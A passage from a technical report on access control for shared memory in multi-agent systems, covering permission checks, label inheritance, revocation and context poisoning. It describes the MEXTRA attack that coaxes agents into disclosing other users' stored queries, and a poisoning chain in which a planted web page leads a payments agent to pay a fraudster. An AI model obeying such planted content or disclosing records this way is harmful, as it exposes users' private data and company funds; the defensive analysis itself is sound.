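| Cache | The memory reuses a result it prepared for the billing agent | The new requester, under current permissions |
| Re-assignment | Another agent makes the support agent the owner of E1 | The right to move the entry, and the new owner's right to read it |

Graph traversal means following stored links from one entry to another. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a system called Retrieval Pivot that checks authorization at every hop. Checking only the last entry would not be enough, because the path itself can reveal confidential information. For example, the support agent could learn that a public entry about a customer derives from a note in the fraud file, even if it never reads the note.

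Aggregates are harder to filter because they return a number rather than entries. If the support agent asks how many fraud notes exist about one customer and the answer is 1, the agent knows roughly what E1 contains. The memory therefore has to drop forbidden entries before counting. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), on agents that query company databases, likewise puts the policy checks before the query runs. It also covers ambiguous questions. A system that asks "which Miller do you mean?" and lists the candidates may disclose one the user has no right to know about, so it has to check permissions before listing them.

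A cache can leak if it identifies a stored result only by the wording of the question, since the support agent then gets whatever the billing agent got for the same words. Adding the agent, user and purpose to the cache key prevents this, but the cache can still return a result after the permission to read it has ended. Storing only the ranking and checking access again each time is safer. Liu likewise treats a retry of a failed model call as a new attempt that needs a new check, because somebody may have revoked a permission in the meantime.

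### Filtering before or after ranking

Within a search, the memory can apply the rule before or after it ranks the entries, and this affects what a permitted reader finds. Suppose the support agent asks about the disputed March charge and the memory should return five entries. These are the nine best matches:

| Rank | Entry | Similarity | May the support agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1, the dispute note | 0.91 | No |
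| 2 | Invoice check for the same customer | 0.89 | No |
| 3 | Another customer's dispute | 0.88 | No |
| 4 | Refund policy | 0.84 | Yes |
| 5 | Finance memo on suspected fraud | 0.83 | No |
| 6 | How to read an invoice | 0.80 | Yes |
| 7 | Dates of the monthly charges | 0.77 | Yes |
| 8 | Reply template for billing questions | 0.74 | Yes |
| 9 | Opening hours of the billing desk | 0.70 | Yes |

If the memory takes the top five entries and then filters them, it removes four and returns only the refund policy. If it filters first, it ranks only permitted entries and returns numbers 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both methods keep E1 out of the context, but the first leaves out four permitted entries because forbidden ones took their places in the top five. It can also leak a little information, because an agent that gets one entry instead of five may infer that the memory holds close matches it isn't allowed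 to see.

The usual remedy is to fetch more candidates than needed. If the memory fetches n candidates, removes the forbidden ones and keeps the best k, it returns a full result only when

F ≤ n − k

where F is the number of forbidden entries that rank above the k-th permitted one. Here F is 4 and k is 5, so the memory has to fetch at least nine. In practice nobody knows F in advance, and it tends to be largest for questions about sensitive subjects.

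Liu used synthetic conversation histories to measure how often facts about other people crowd permitted evidence out of search results. An unfiltered search found 97.4% of the permitted evidence in its top five results when there were no competing facts, but only 61.6% when there were eight. Filtering before ranking kept the figure at 97.4%. Filtering after ranking did equally well in this test, but only because the search fetched 20 candidates, so the eight forbidden facts left room for permitted ones.

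Practitioners disagree about whether to check authorization before or after retrieval. *Authorization-First Retrieval* (Namboothiri, 2026), cited by Liu, argues that in systems where several agents search documents, authorization must come before any learned component, because a pipeline that retrieves first and filters later inherently exposes unauthorized content. The documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, recommends checking after retrieval but before the documents reach the language model.

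The disagreement depends partly on what counts as exposure. If exposure means that forbidden text reaches the model that writes the answer, a reliable filter just before the context prevents it. In Liu's test, the filter applied after ranking let no forbidden item through. However, many pipelines have another model in between, such as one that reorders or summarizes the candidates. A filter placed after that model comes too late, because the model has already read E1 and may have mixed its content into text that the filter can't separate. Namboothiri's order is therefore the safer default. OpenFGA's order is defensible when no other model reads the candidates before the check and the search fetches enough of them.

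Forbidden entries can still affect search results even when they are filtered out before ranking. Keyword search commonly gives a word more weight the rarer it is in the whole store. If many hidden notes mention fraud, the word "fraud" counts for less in everyone's searches, which can change the order of permitted results. Liu excludes this effect from the guarantee because preventing it would require separate statistics for each audience. Exact vector search avoids the problem because each similarity score depends only on the query and one entry.

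### Why filters cause trouble for approximate indexes

The approximate index of a large memory is typically a graph such as HNSW, which links each vector to some of its near neighbours. A search enters the graph at one point and moves repeatedly to neighbours closer to the query. It keeps a queue of the best candidates so far, commonly five to ten times as long as the list it returns. The search is fast because it skips most of the vectors.

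This works less well when the requester may read only a small part of the store. If the memory filters after the search, the queue fills up with forbidden entries. If it removes the forbidden vectors from the graph instead, it may also remove the links that led to permitted ones. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the cost of the first option with an inflation factor

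λ = ⌈ (entries in the index) / (entries in the index that the requester may read) ⌉

To find as many permitted entries as before, the search needs a queue λ times as long. Suppose the company's memory grows to 10,000 entries and the support agent may read 500 of them. Then λ is 20, and a search for five entries that used a queue of 50 now needs a queue of 1,000. Even this may be too short for some questions, because λ is an average over the whole index. For example, a question about disputes leads the search to a part of the graph where nearly all the neighbours are confidential dispute notes.

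The other extreme is a separate index for each role, containing only what that role may read. This avoids wasted search work but requires storing every shared entry several times. Han and colleagues propose a compromise that groups entries by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. They also find that one common index with filtering afterwards is more efficient when the requester may read most of the data.

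Their method relies on a small, mostly fixed set of roles, which attribute rules do not provide. With three clearance levels and six purposes, the company's read rule produces up to 18 different views of the same memory, because only the lower of the agent's and the user's clearances matters. The role explosion that ABAC avoids in the policy can therefore return in the index. A small company can avoid this problem by filtering first and then scoring every remaining entry. Han and colleagues found that such a complete scan is faster than HNSW on small groups.

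### The tests of MemClaw

Margalit and colleagues ran the most detailed test of these routes on a working service. They built MemClaw, a memory service for agents, and ArgusFleet, an open-source program that tests it through its ordinary interface. They acknowledge that this is not an independent audit, and they did not compare MemClaw with other memory systems. But they published the logs behind their numbers and prominently reported results that made their product look bad.

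MemClaw divides each customer's memory, called a tenant, into fleets of agents. Each entry is for one agent (agent scope), that agent's fleet (fleet scope) or everyone in the tenant (tenant scope). Agents also have a trust level from 0 to 3. Level 1 allows an agent to write in its own fleet, level 2 to read in other fleets and level 3 to write in them. This is a simple attribute policy without a purpose condition.

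For the leakage test, Margalit and colleagues created four fleets of six agents in one tenant. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself. Each of the 24 agents then tried to get all eight secrets, which makes 192 probes. The scope rule permitted 28 of them and forbade 164.

Each agent first searched for the secret using the secret's text as the query. The search returned the entry in 72 of the 164 forbidden cases (44%) and missed it in 4 of the 28 permitted cases. Margalit and colleagues conclude that the fleet filter only partly restricts the search, and they attribute the missed entries to ranking by similarity.

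The design of the test suggests a more specific explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss. The search may have returned every fleet secret to everyone and every private secret to no one, including its owner. Each of the four fleet secrets was forbidden to 18 outside agents, and 4 × 18 is exactly 72. The four missed entries also match the four agents who should have found their own private secrets. These totals fit the explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, 44% reflects the mix of secrets in the test and does not estimate how often a typical forbidden search succeeds.

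The test ran these searches with a key for the whole tenant and specified the agent's fleet in a field of the request. The result therefore shows that the filter was unreliable, but not what an agent with its own restricted key could have found.

#### The fetch route that ignored the agent

On the fetch route, the tenant-wide key retrieved all 164 entries that the scope rule would have withheld from individual agents. This alone was not a fault, because the key is meant to give access to the whole tenant. One could argue in the route's defence that it would have refused a single agent's key.

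Margalit and colleagues tested that defence with two agent keys from the same fleet, one at trust level 1 and one at level 2. The service recognised both agents correctly, but the level 1 agent could fetch an entry from another fleet, which its level should have prevented. The function that handled the fetch checked only whether the tenant matched. It discarded the agent's identity and ignored the agent's fleet, the agent's trust level and the entry's scope. Anyone in the tenant who learned an entry's identifier could therefore read the entry, and identifiers were not kept secret.

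The service's operators fixed the function the next day, May 31, 2026, by adding the missing scope conditions. In a re-test with 96 fetches, agents at level 1 got none of the 36 entries they requested from other fleets, while agents at level 2 got all 36 they requested. The fetch now answers a forbidden request with "not found", so it doesn't reveal that the entry exists. The re-test covered only the fetch route, and the paper reports no equivalent repair of the search. The evidence for the original fault is weaker than that for the repair, because it consists of a small test on one day and a code inspection, and nobody can repeat the test on the corrected service.

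The company in the example could have made the same mistake even with a correct policy, correct labels and reliable agent identities. It could reduce the risk by sending every read through one shared function and testing each route with a forbidden request whenever developers change the software.

#### The search test that found no leaks

In another test, one agent wrote 40 facts for its fleet. Three agents from the same fleet and two from outside then searched for each fact, again using its text. The fleet's agents found the fact in 117 of 120 searches, while the outside agents found none in 80.

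This is hard to reconcile with the 72 leaks in 164 searches, and the paper does not explain the difference. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the 95% confidence intervals are 37% to 52% for the first test and 0% to 5% for the second. Ranking cannot explain it either, since the same queries returned the facts for nearly all permitted readers. The outsiders searched only once, while permitted readers could keep trying for 30 seconds, but the facts were searchable well before the first attempt. Both tests took place before the repair and involved entries with fleet scope.

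The remaining possibilities are that the two tests called the search differently or that the filter behaved differently with different contents in the store. The published logs may show which is right. Until somebody checks them, the 0 of 80 result is weak evidence that the search kept fleets apart, because in another test of the same service on the same day it did not.

#### Provenance, duplicates and re-assignment

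Margalit and colleagues also tested whether the service can trace an entry back to its sources. They wrote 50 chains of four entries, such as an observation, a hypothesis, a countermeasure and a check, each linked to the one before. The test program then fetched the entries in each chain, working back from the last. It recovered all 50 chains with the correct writer at each step, typically in about 0.3 seconds per fetch. In earlier runs, some chains had broken because the service rejected writes that came too fast. Because the test program supplied the links itself, the result shows that MemClaw preserves a provenance record, but not that the record is true. Tracing sources is also a form of graph traversal, and the test used the same fetch route that ignored the agent's identity.

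A fourth experiment found that permitted readers may get outdated information. MemClaw has a detector that marks an old entry as outdated when a new one contradicts it, but a filter that rejects near-duplicates runs first. Statements such as "the service runs in region A" and "the service runs in region B" are almost identical as text, so the filter can reject the second before it reaches the detector. Of 400 writes, the filter rejected 206. In the 90 pairs where both writes got through, the detector worked every time. Many rejected texts were exact duplicates, partly because the test's wording had little variety, so the experiment doesn't show how often the filter rejects real corrections.

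The order of the duplicate filter and the contradiction detector matters for E3, the note with the false bank details. If the filter runs first and a clerk later enters the supplier's real account number in the same wording, the filter may discard the correction as a duplicate, and the payments agent will continue to read E3. Margalit and colleagues suggest running the contradiction detector first for entries that state a fact in structured form. A duplicate filter could also become a read route if it compares a new entry with entries that the writer is not allowed to see, because the writer can infer from a rejection that something similar exists.

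MemClaw requires trust level 3 to re-assign an entry to another agent. This protects the route, but it also prevents agents with lower trust levels from transferring entries within their own fleet. Margalit and colleagues would allow such transfers at the level needed to write for the fleet and require level 3 only for transfers across fleets. That is reasonable for entries the whole fleet may already read. Private entries need more care, because the transfer gives the receiving agent a new right to read them.

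### Getting private data out by asking for it

Agents can also disclose what they have read to a user who words a query in a certain way. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) reports an attack called MEXTRA, in which the attacker can only send queries, as any user can. Each query has two parts. The first part asks for earlier users' queries that the agent has retrieved from memory into its context, for example by claiming that the attacker has lost them. The second part requests them in a form that suits the agent's normal work, such as text entered in a shop's search box.

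Thirty attacking queries extracted 50 user queries from an agent that answers questions about health records and 26 from one that shops online. Both agents ran on GPT-4o and had 200 stored records each. When the attack left out its second part, the shopping agent disclosed only 6 queries, because it had no suitable way to output the text.

These results depended largely on how many entries the searches retrieved. The 30 queries retrieved 55 different records for the health agent and 27 for the shopping agent, and the agents disclosed almost all of them. A larger memory leaked more records but a smaller share of its contents. The health agent disclosed 31 records from a memory of 50 and 59 from a memory of 500. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may refuse such requests more often.

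Neither agent had any access control between users. The paper notes that separating users' memories would limit the attack. A read rule applied on every route would also limit it, because the search would no longer retrieve other users' records. Clever wording would not help the attacker get past such a rule. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* (2026), for example, determines which documents a model may receive without reading the text of the request.

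A read rule does not protect entries that the agent and its user are allowed to read. Suppose a customer uses the MEXTRA method in an email to the support agent. The company's rule still withholds E4, the list of late payers, but internal notes meant for answering customers enter the context, and the agent may copy them into its reply. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat the customer as a reader too. Liu's rule does this for conversations by admitting an entry only if everyone present may see it. The support agent would then have to answer from public entries and the customer's own records, without the internal notes that improve its answers.

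Private records can also leak through the external tools that an agent calls. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) found that existing methods of isolating users' memories did not prevent this. An agent can be correctly allowed to read a record and then send it to someone who has no right to it.

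## Access labels on summaries and other derived entries

Checking every read route keeps the support agent from fetching E1, but another agent can still reveal E1's contents by writing about them. Suppose the company asks the billing agent for a weekly review of each account. The company adds that purpose to E1's list and sets the lowest classification for review notes at internal, because most reviews contain nothing sensitive. The billing agent reads E1 and E2 and stores a new entry, E5, marked internal: "Standard plan, ten user accounts. Finance suspects fraud over the March charge." When the support agent later looks up the customer to answer an email, the search returns E5.

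| Step | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Billing reads E1 for the review | Allow | The clearance suffices and the purpose is on E1's list |
| Billing reads E2 for the review | Allow | E2 is public and allows any purpose |
| Billing creates E5, marked internal | Allow | The label meets the minimum for reviews |
| Support reads E5 to answer a customer | Allow | The clearance suffices and review notes are open to customer service |

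Every decision follows the policy, yet the support agent now knows what E1 contains. E5 is a derived entry, meaning one made from other entries, such as a summary or a merged fact. The policy checks E5's label but has no condition relating it to the labels of E1 and E2. Notes from dispute tasks avoid this problem only because the company requires them to be confidential. That requirement also restricts access to a note the agent wrote during a dispute using only the product manual.

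E5's label has to come from its sources, because examining its text more carefully would not be reliable. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared memory that records where entries come from, points out that a score computed from an entry's content alone cannot show whether one of its ancestors is private.

### The rule against writing down

Military computing faced the same problem when people with different clearances began to share machines. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, ordinary operating systems could usually protect users' programs from one another, but they could not stop a user with a Secret clearance from tricking a Top Secret user into releasing information through a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function. The victim was allowed to read the Top Secret file, and the program used that access to copy the file to where others could read it.

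David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the US research organisation MITRE, answered with two rules in 1973. A process may not read above its clearance, and it may not write below it. The ban on writing down is the new part. Together the rules mean that a process *p* can move information from an object *a* to an object *b* only if

class(*a*) ≤ class(*p*) ≤ class(*b*)

The billing agent has confidential clearance, so under these rules it could store E5 only as a confidential entry. This holds even if the agent misjudges the text or a hidden instruction misleads it. But the agent could never write a public note about invoice dates, because the rules depend on what it could have read rather than what it did read.

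Some early systems started a process at a low class and raised it when the process opened a file of a higher class. If the company did the same, each task would start at public and rise to confidential when E1 entered the context. A task that had read only E2 could still write entries that everyone can read. The program would have to clear the context between tasks, because otherwise the billing agent could carry the contents of E1 into a new task that starts at public.

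### Denning's lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, turned such rules into a general theory. Most access controls of the time governed immediate access to an object and ignored the paths along which information could travel afterwards. Denning's model has a set of security classes, a relation A → B, which means that information in class A may flow into class B, and an operator ⊕ that combines classes. A value computed from several objects has the class

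class(f(a₁, …, aₙ)) = class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ)

and may enter an object b only if that combined class may flow into the class of b. The operator does not depend on the function f. This is useful here because nobody can specify exactly what a language model does when it summarises.

Denning shows that A ⊕ B has to be the least upper bound of A and B, the lowest class into which both may flow. A finite set of classes with this ordering and such bounds is a lattice. When the classes form a simple ladder, as in public < internal < confidential, A ⊕ B is the higher of the two. In Denning's richer example, which has medical, financial and criminal records, a text that combines medical and financial information may flow only into an object labelled for both.

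The company can combine allowed purposes in a similar way. A shorter list is more restrictive, so purposes combine by intersection. For an entry d derived from a set of sources S,

classification(d) = max { classification(s) : s ∈ S }

purposes(d) = ⋂ { purposes(s) : s ∈ S }

E5 therefore becomes confidential, with dispute resolution and the account review as its only purposes. The support agent fails both conditions. More generally, anyone who satisfies the read rule for d also satisfies it for every source. A clearance that reaches the maximum reaches each source's classification, and a purpose in the intersection is on each source's list. (Untrusted origin passes to derived entries by a similar rule, which matters for poisoning.)

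The safest choice for S is everything that was in the context when the agent wrote the entry, including entries it seems to have ignored. Denning shows why with a small program that sets b to 0 if a = 0. If b was not 0 at the start, anyone who sees b at the end knows whether a was 0, even when the program did not change b. Likewise, the billing agent might read E1 and write only "Ask this customer to pay in advance". The note repeats nothing from E1, but the agent would not have written it without reading E1.

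This choice also restricts many harmless entries. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, tries to restrict fewer of them. It splits a conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate memories, and determines which segments support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive labels under which the memory remains valid, while keeping any loss of usefulness within a set limit. The sentence about ten user accounts could stay public while the sentence about fraud became confidential. The company's memory would be more useful, but keeping its secrets would depend on identifying the supporting segments correctly, which could fail for text like the advice about paying in advance.

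### Audiences and the four treatments of a derived entry

Liu applies label inheritance to a personal agent that talks with different people on its owner's behalf. The label in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* is a set of people or agents instead of a level. An entry m has the audience Aud(m), consisting of the participants present when the agent recorded it, and the owner belongs to every audience. In a later conversation C at time t, with viewers V(C), the memory admits the entries

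Adm(C, t) = { m : Current(m, t) ∧ ∃A ∈ AuthSets(m, t) : V(C) ⊆ A }

AuthSets(m, t) contains Aud(m) and any further audiences that someone has explicitly granted. At least one of these sets must contain everyone present. Current(m, t) requires that the record of m's sources is complete and that nobody has revoked, replaced, frozen or quarantined m or any of its sources. If the software cannot establish who is present, it assumes anybody might be and allows only public entries.

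A derived entry gets one of four treatments:

| Treatment | When Liu applies it | What happens to the account review |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | The sources can stay apart | One entry about the plan for everyone, another about the dispute for billing |
| Intersection | The result is one indivisible text | One review, for those who may read all of its sources |
| Explicit grant | An authenticated person decides to share this particular entry | The review keeps its audience and gains one more |
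| Suppression | The source record is incomplete, or a source was reachable only through a grant | The memory does not store the review, or quarantines it |

Separate copies lose the least information, but the program has to separate the sources before it calls the model. If E1 and E2 are in the same context, the text about the plan may contain traces of the dispute. The company would have to generate the summary once for each audience.

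The intersection is simple to compute. Leave the owner and the purposes aside, and treat an entry's audience as the agents that may read it. Suppose the billing agent keeps one running review and merges another entry into it every week:

| Week | New source | Audience of the source | Audience of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E2, the product note | Support, billing, research, payments | Support, billing, research, payments |
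| 2 | Complaints about late deliveries | Support, billing, research | Support, billing, research |
| 3 | Price agreement with a supplier | Billing, research, payments | Billing, research |
| 4 | E1, the dispute note | Billing | Billing |

By week 4, only the agent that wrote the review can read it. Adding more sources can't restore the other agents' access, because an intersection never grows. If an agent may read 90% of entries, and its access to each source is independent of its access to the others, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being allowed to read a summary of ten sources and about a 12% chance for a summary of twenty. Real sources on one subject tend to have similar audiences, so access will usually shrink less than this as sources are added.

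Grants can widen access again. A finance clerk could read the review, decide that the support agent should have it, and add the audience {billing, support}. Another clerk might later grant it to {billing, payments}. Liu keeps these sets separate. The support agent can receive the review, and so can the payments agent, but a conversation that includes both cannot, because neither set contains both. Merging the sets would let that conversation receive the review, although no clerk approved it.

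Grants also do not pass to derived entries. If someone summarises the review, the memory computes the summary's audience from Aud alone. Stored text cannot create a permission, because a grant requires an authenticated decision by a person or process outside it. These rules create human work, and a company that produces hundreds of summaries a day will either leave most of them restricted or have clerks who approve them without reading.

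Liu accepts such over-restriction on principle. The earlier *Authorization Before Context* does not widen a fact's audience even when several contacts independently know the fact, because the software would have to infer this from content and could be wrong. Its system also shows a knowledge graph summary only to the owner if the summary may combine facts meant for different audiences and lacks a source record for each fact.

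### What the experiment established

Liu generated 10,000 fictional histories of group conversations on eight themes, such as family travel and housing inspections, and used them to test two audience-bound memories. One stored entries in ordinary tables and the other in a graph. A search without audience checks put forbidden entries into 82% of its 100,000 contexts, while the two memories assembled 200,000 contexts in total and put none into any of them. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the admission rule, so it is mainly evidence that the software implements the rule correctly.

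The effect on usefulness was less predictable. Liu measured recall, here the share of the relevant and permitted evidence that reached the top five results. Recall was 0.972 for the audience-bound memories, 0.674 for the unrestricted search and 0.740 for a memory that kept every session separate. The gain of about 0.30 over the unrestricted search reflects the crowding-out described earlier. The gain of 0.23 over separate memories supports sharing one labelled store rather than isolating each conversation. These figures come from generated data that included competing facts about other people by design, so they do not predict the gain in an ordinary office.

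Liu could not establish that audience labels make the model less likely to give a fact about one person when asked about another. The unrestricted search led to 7 such errors in 9,984 judged answers, and each audience-bound memory led to none in nearly as many. The statistical test, fixed in advance, subtracts a safety margin of at least 0.0017 from the observed difference, which was only about 0.0007, so it could not have confirmed the effect at such a low error rate. A simpler test chosen afterwards gives p = 0.0078, because all seven differing cases favoured the audience labels, but Liu rightly treats that result as exploratory. AI models judged the answers, and no human checked their judgements.

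There is much less evidence for the rules on derived entries than for the headline numbers. Liu tested these rules separately, case by case. In eight matched cases, the derived entry always stayed available under intersection and never did under blanket suppression, a result that nearly follows from how the two treatments are defined. In a trial inside an existing agent memory, the agent wrongly declined to answer in all five attempts at one intersection case. Even when a correct label permits the use of a summary, the search must also find it and the model must use it.

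### What the labels assume

The guarantee requires that the memory knows who is present. Email addresses, telephone numbers and workspace accounts identify the participants, and a program called the identity resolver matches each identifier to one person or agent. If it assigns an address to the wrong person, the memory will correctly apply the rule to the wrong audience. Liu compared four ways of handling doubtful identity evidence, such as conflicting, missing or forged identifiers:

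| Policy until the doubt is resolved | Forbidden entries exposed | Permitted entries lost |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed anyway | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Allow public entries only | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Quarantine new entries | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Let only the owner read new entries | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

The probes were few and constructed, but they show that caution has a considerable downside, and that how large it is depends on the form the caution takes. For the company, letting a responsible clerk see doubtful entries would probably be better than quarantining them.

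The list of sources must also be correct. Liu's software builds it from the records that a transformation actually used, and no language model may create or change a source identifier. A company would lose this protection if it asked the billing agent to list its own sources, just as it would if it trusted a purpose that the agent declares.

Labels also have to last as long as the entries they describe. *MemLineage* (2026) notes that Fides, the information flow system mentioned earlier, erases its labels when a planning run ends. This is fine if nothing outlasts the run, but a summary written to shared memory does, so the memory has to store the label with the entry.

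### When permitted entries add up to a secret

Inheritance makes a summary at least as restricted as its sources. Tallam objects that this may not be enough, because sources that an agent may read individually can together reveal something forbidden. Suppose the support agent may read two internal entries. According to one, the company holds refunds above €500 only for customers under investigation for fraud. According to the other, the Miller account has a refund of €620 on hold. The suspicion against Miller appears in neither entry, but anyone who reads both can infer it without seeing E1.

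Labels that combine sources cannot prevent this. In Denning's lattice, if A may flow into C and B may flow into C, then A ⊕ B may also flow into C. Liu's intersection has the same property, because anyone who belongs to both audiences belongs to their intersection. Denning describes a database that controls access to names, salaries and name-salary pairs separately. A lattice does this by withholding either the names or the salaries from anyone who may not see the pairs. The support agent needs both the refund policy and the list of held refunds for its work, so neither can be withheld from it.

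The problem is older than AI, and Tallam traces it to statistical databases and the handling of classified information, where it is called the mosaic effect. Agents make it harder because they choose their sources as they go, and the person who receives an answer may not know what went into it. Tallam cites an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks and succeeded in 71% of cases across 14 business scenarios. That figure covers four mechanisms, including bulk access and hidden data transfers, so it does not measure how often inference from combined data succeeds. Work by Li, which Tallam also cites, is closer to the Miller case. In that work, agents with web search linked anonymised interviews to individuals through steps that were each harmless.

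Tallam argues that ABAC misses such combinations because it treats each access decision independently. This is true of the company's read rule, but a rule can test history if the memory supplies it as an attribute. Let H(c) be the entries already read in the current task, and let the company keep a list 𝒦 of combinations it does not allow. It could then add the prohibition

forbid(a, e, read, c) if ∃K ∈ 𝒦 : e ∈ K ∧ K ⊆ H(c) ∪ {e}

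The support agent could read either entry about refunds, but not both. This rule is a form of one remedy Tallam proposes, which is to set policies on which resources may be combined. Its weakness is that somebody has to foresee and list each dangerous combination, such as the refund policy and the held refund. The system must also keep a history across tasks of what the agent and its user have read and what other agents have told them. Otherwise the support agent could read one entry in one task and the other in a later task.

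Tallam also suggests recording which resources contributed to a result, so that a reviewer can inspect them afterwards, and tracking dependencies while agents work. Tallam reports that PCAS, a monitor that keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. This is good evidence that a monitor can help enforce written policies, but it doesn't show that one can recognise a revealing combination that nobody thought of. Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved.

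Withholding a source can also make a summary misleading. In Tallam's example, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, but the retrieval agent may not read a committee's memo about one of them. The analyst may receive a partial summary, but only if it is not presented as complete. However, the analyst can infer from a note about missing material that a restricted document probably exists. The analyst's company has to decide whether this small leak is worse than a summary that wrongly appears complete. The leak seems preferable when the decision is about buying a business.

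### Revoking access after a summary exists

A label computed when an agent writes a summary can become outdated. Suppose the research agent summarises E2 and an internal note about a planned price change, and labels the summary internal. If a manager later raises the note's label to confidential, the support agent can no longer read the note but can still read the summary.

The company could have the memory recheck a derived entry's sources at every read, and release the entry only if the requester may currently read all of them. Any label change would then apply at the next read, but summaries with many sources would need more checks. If a source has disappeared, default deny would make the summary unreadable too. Under Liu's rule, revoking a source makes every entry derived from it non-current. Revoking a grant deletes one record, and removing a participant deletes them from every stored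 audience. All of these changes apply from the next model call. Liu describes them as simple but did not test them.

Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, propose a cheaper check for revoked sources. Every source has a counter that starts at zero and rises by one whenever its owner revokes or corrects it. A summary stores the counter values of all its direct and indirect sources. Let n(s) be the current counter of source s, and n_d(s) the value stored with summary d. The stored label is valid only if

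n_d(s) = n(s) for every source s of d

If the price note's counter was 0 when the research agent used it and is 1 now, the check fails the next time somebody retrieves the summary. The memory does not have to find and delete every copy in caches, indexes and backups. The current counters are kept outside the backups, so restoring an old backup cannot make the summary valid again. However, even correcting a spelling mistake in the note would invalidate the summary, and the company would have to produce a new one.

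After a failed check, ClawMMU gives the summary a new label as if it had just arrived. A company worried about leaks should refuse the summary until someone has reviewed it, because the text still contains the revoked information. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues have not implemented the design and do not claim that it keeps readable content confidential. They compared seven earlier systems, using the papers that describe them, and found that only MemTX fully revokes derived memory.

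Revoking access can itself reveal information. Denning warned that raising an object's class may hide it from a user, who can then learn from its disappearance. For example, if a summary about prices vanishes from the support agent's results on the day the manager reclassifies the note, the agent may infer that prices are about to change.

Tallam compares three times to check access during a long task. A check at the start is simple, but lets an agent go on reading after someone has revoked its access. A check at every read prevents this, though the task may then fail halfway. A check before delivery keeps the result from the user but may waste the work. Credentials that expire after a fixed time are a poor substitute for checking, because agents work fast. An agent that reads ten entries a second with a token valid for five minutes could make 3,000 reads after the revocation. Tallam cites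 Parakhin's proof that limiting the number of operations gives a bound that doesn't depend on speed. With a limit of 50 reads per token, the agent could make at most 50 more.

None of these methods affects text that has already left the memory. If the support agent quoted the price summary in an email, the customer still has the email. Tallam therefore requires that a company be able to trace all results derived from an improper read, across agents, and flag for review any that were already delivered. The company can do this with the same record of sources that determines a summary's label, provided it also logs which entries were in the context when an agent sent something out.

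## Context poisoning and the right to write

Access labels keep E1, the dispute note, from agents that have no right to read it. But they do not protect the company from E3, the note with a supplier's false bank details, because the payments agent is meant to read such notes. So the company must also control what enters the memory. This is harder, because an agent with the right to write can store something false after reading an unreliable web page.

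### What counts as context poisoning

Context poisoning is the planting of content that an agent will later wrongly trust. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives it a separate category (ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning) in its list of ten risks for AI agents. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, according to OWASP (2025). The security company Palo Alto Networks writes in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* that the category covers retrieval stores, memory and context windows, and that the effects may appear in other sessions or other agents.

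Several other problems can look the same from the payments agent's side:

| Problem | Example at the company | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Context poisoning | A fraudster publishes false bank details and the research agent stores them | Until someone removes the entry and whatever agents derived from it |
| Prompt injection in one session | A web page contains a hidden instruction to send a file to a stranger | Until the program clears the context |
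| Poisoned training data | A developer trains a model on pages that a fraudster has planted | As long as the company uses that model |
| Honest error | The research agent copies one digit of an account number wrongly | Until someone corrects the entry |
| Stale fact | The supplier has changed banks and the memory still gives the old account | Until someone updates the entry |

Prompt injection can be the first step of poisoning if the hidden instruction is to store something. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an injection works only while the malicious text is in the context, whereas poisoning needs one successful write. Poison also doesn't have to contain an instruction. E3, for example, is an ordinary statement about where a supplier banks.

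The store does not record a writer's intent, so it cannot distinguish poison from an honest error. The consequences still differ, because a payment to an account number with a wrong digit will probably fail, while a payment to a fraudster's account will go through. Expiry dates are useful for stale facts but protect poorly against poison, because an attacker can plant the entry shortly before the victim needs it.

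### How E3 reaches the payments agent

1. A fraudster publishes a page that looks like the supplier's announcement of a change of bank.
2. The research agent finds the page while checking the supplier for a purchasing clerk. The page's text enters its context next to the clerk's request.
3. The agent writes E3, as the create rule allows.
4. Nine days later, the payments agent has an invoice to pay and searches for the supplier's bank details. E3 is a close match and the read rule permits it.
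5. The program pastes E3 into the payments agent's context, and the agent transfers the money.

The fraudster never had an account at the company or any access to the memory. At step 2, the text was recognisably from a web page, but by step 5 it looked like a colleague's note. The read rule ignores the sources field, and the model cannot reliably determine which source a statement came from when its context mixes text from several. Dash and colleagues list this poor source attribution among the weaknesses behind poisoning.

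The fraudster also needs the search at step 4 to find the note. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes how an attacker can reword a message until it resembles typical requests on the chosen subject. The attacker takes the typical requests from a public collection of emails and measures the resemblance with an embedding model. In the paper's tests, this model was different from the victim's, so the attacker does not need to know how the memory is built.

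### Routes into the memory

Poisoned content can enter memory through more than web pages. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing policy to save whatever seems useful, or summarize a long session when the context fills up. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. These procedures are the riskiest to poison because they directly determine what the agent does next time.

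Seen from the attacker's side, the routes differ mainly in who performs the write:

| What the attacker controls | How it enters the memory | Who performs the write |
|---|---|---|
| A web page, email, document or calendar invitation | An agent reads it for a task and saves a note, a summary or a procedure | The agent, under its own rights |
| Queries to an agent that many people use | The agent stores its conversations as examples for later ones | The agent, under its own rights |
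| A link that fills in a request to an assistant | A user clicks the link, and the assistant takes the request for the user's own | The assistant, apparently at the user's wish |
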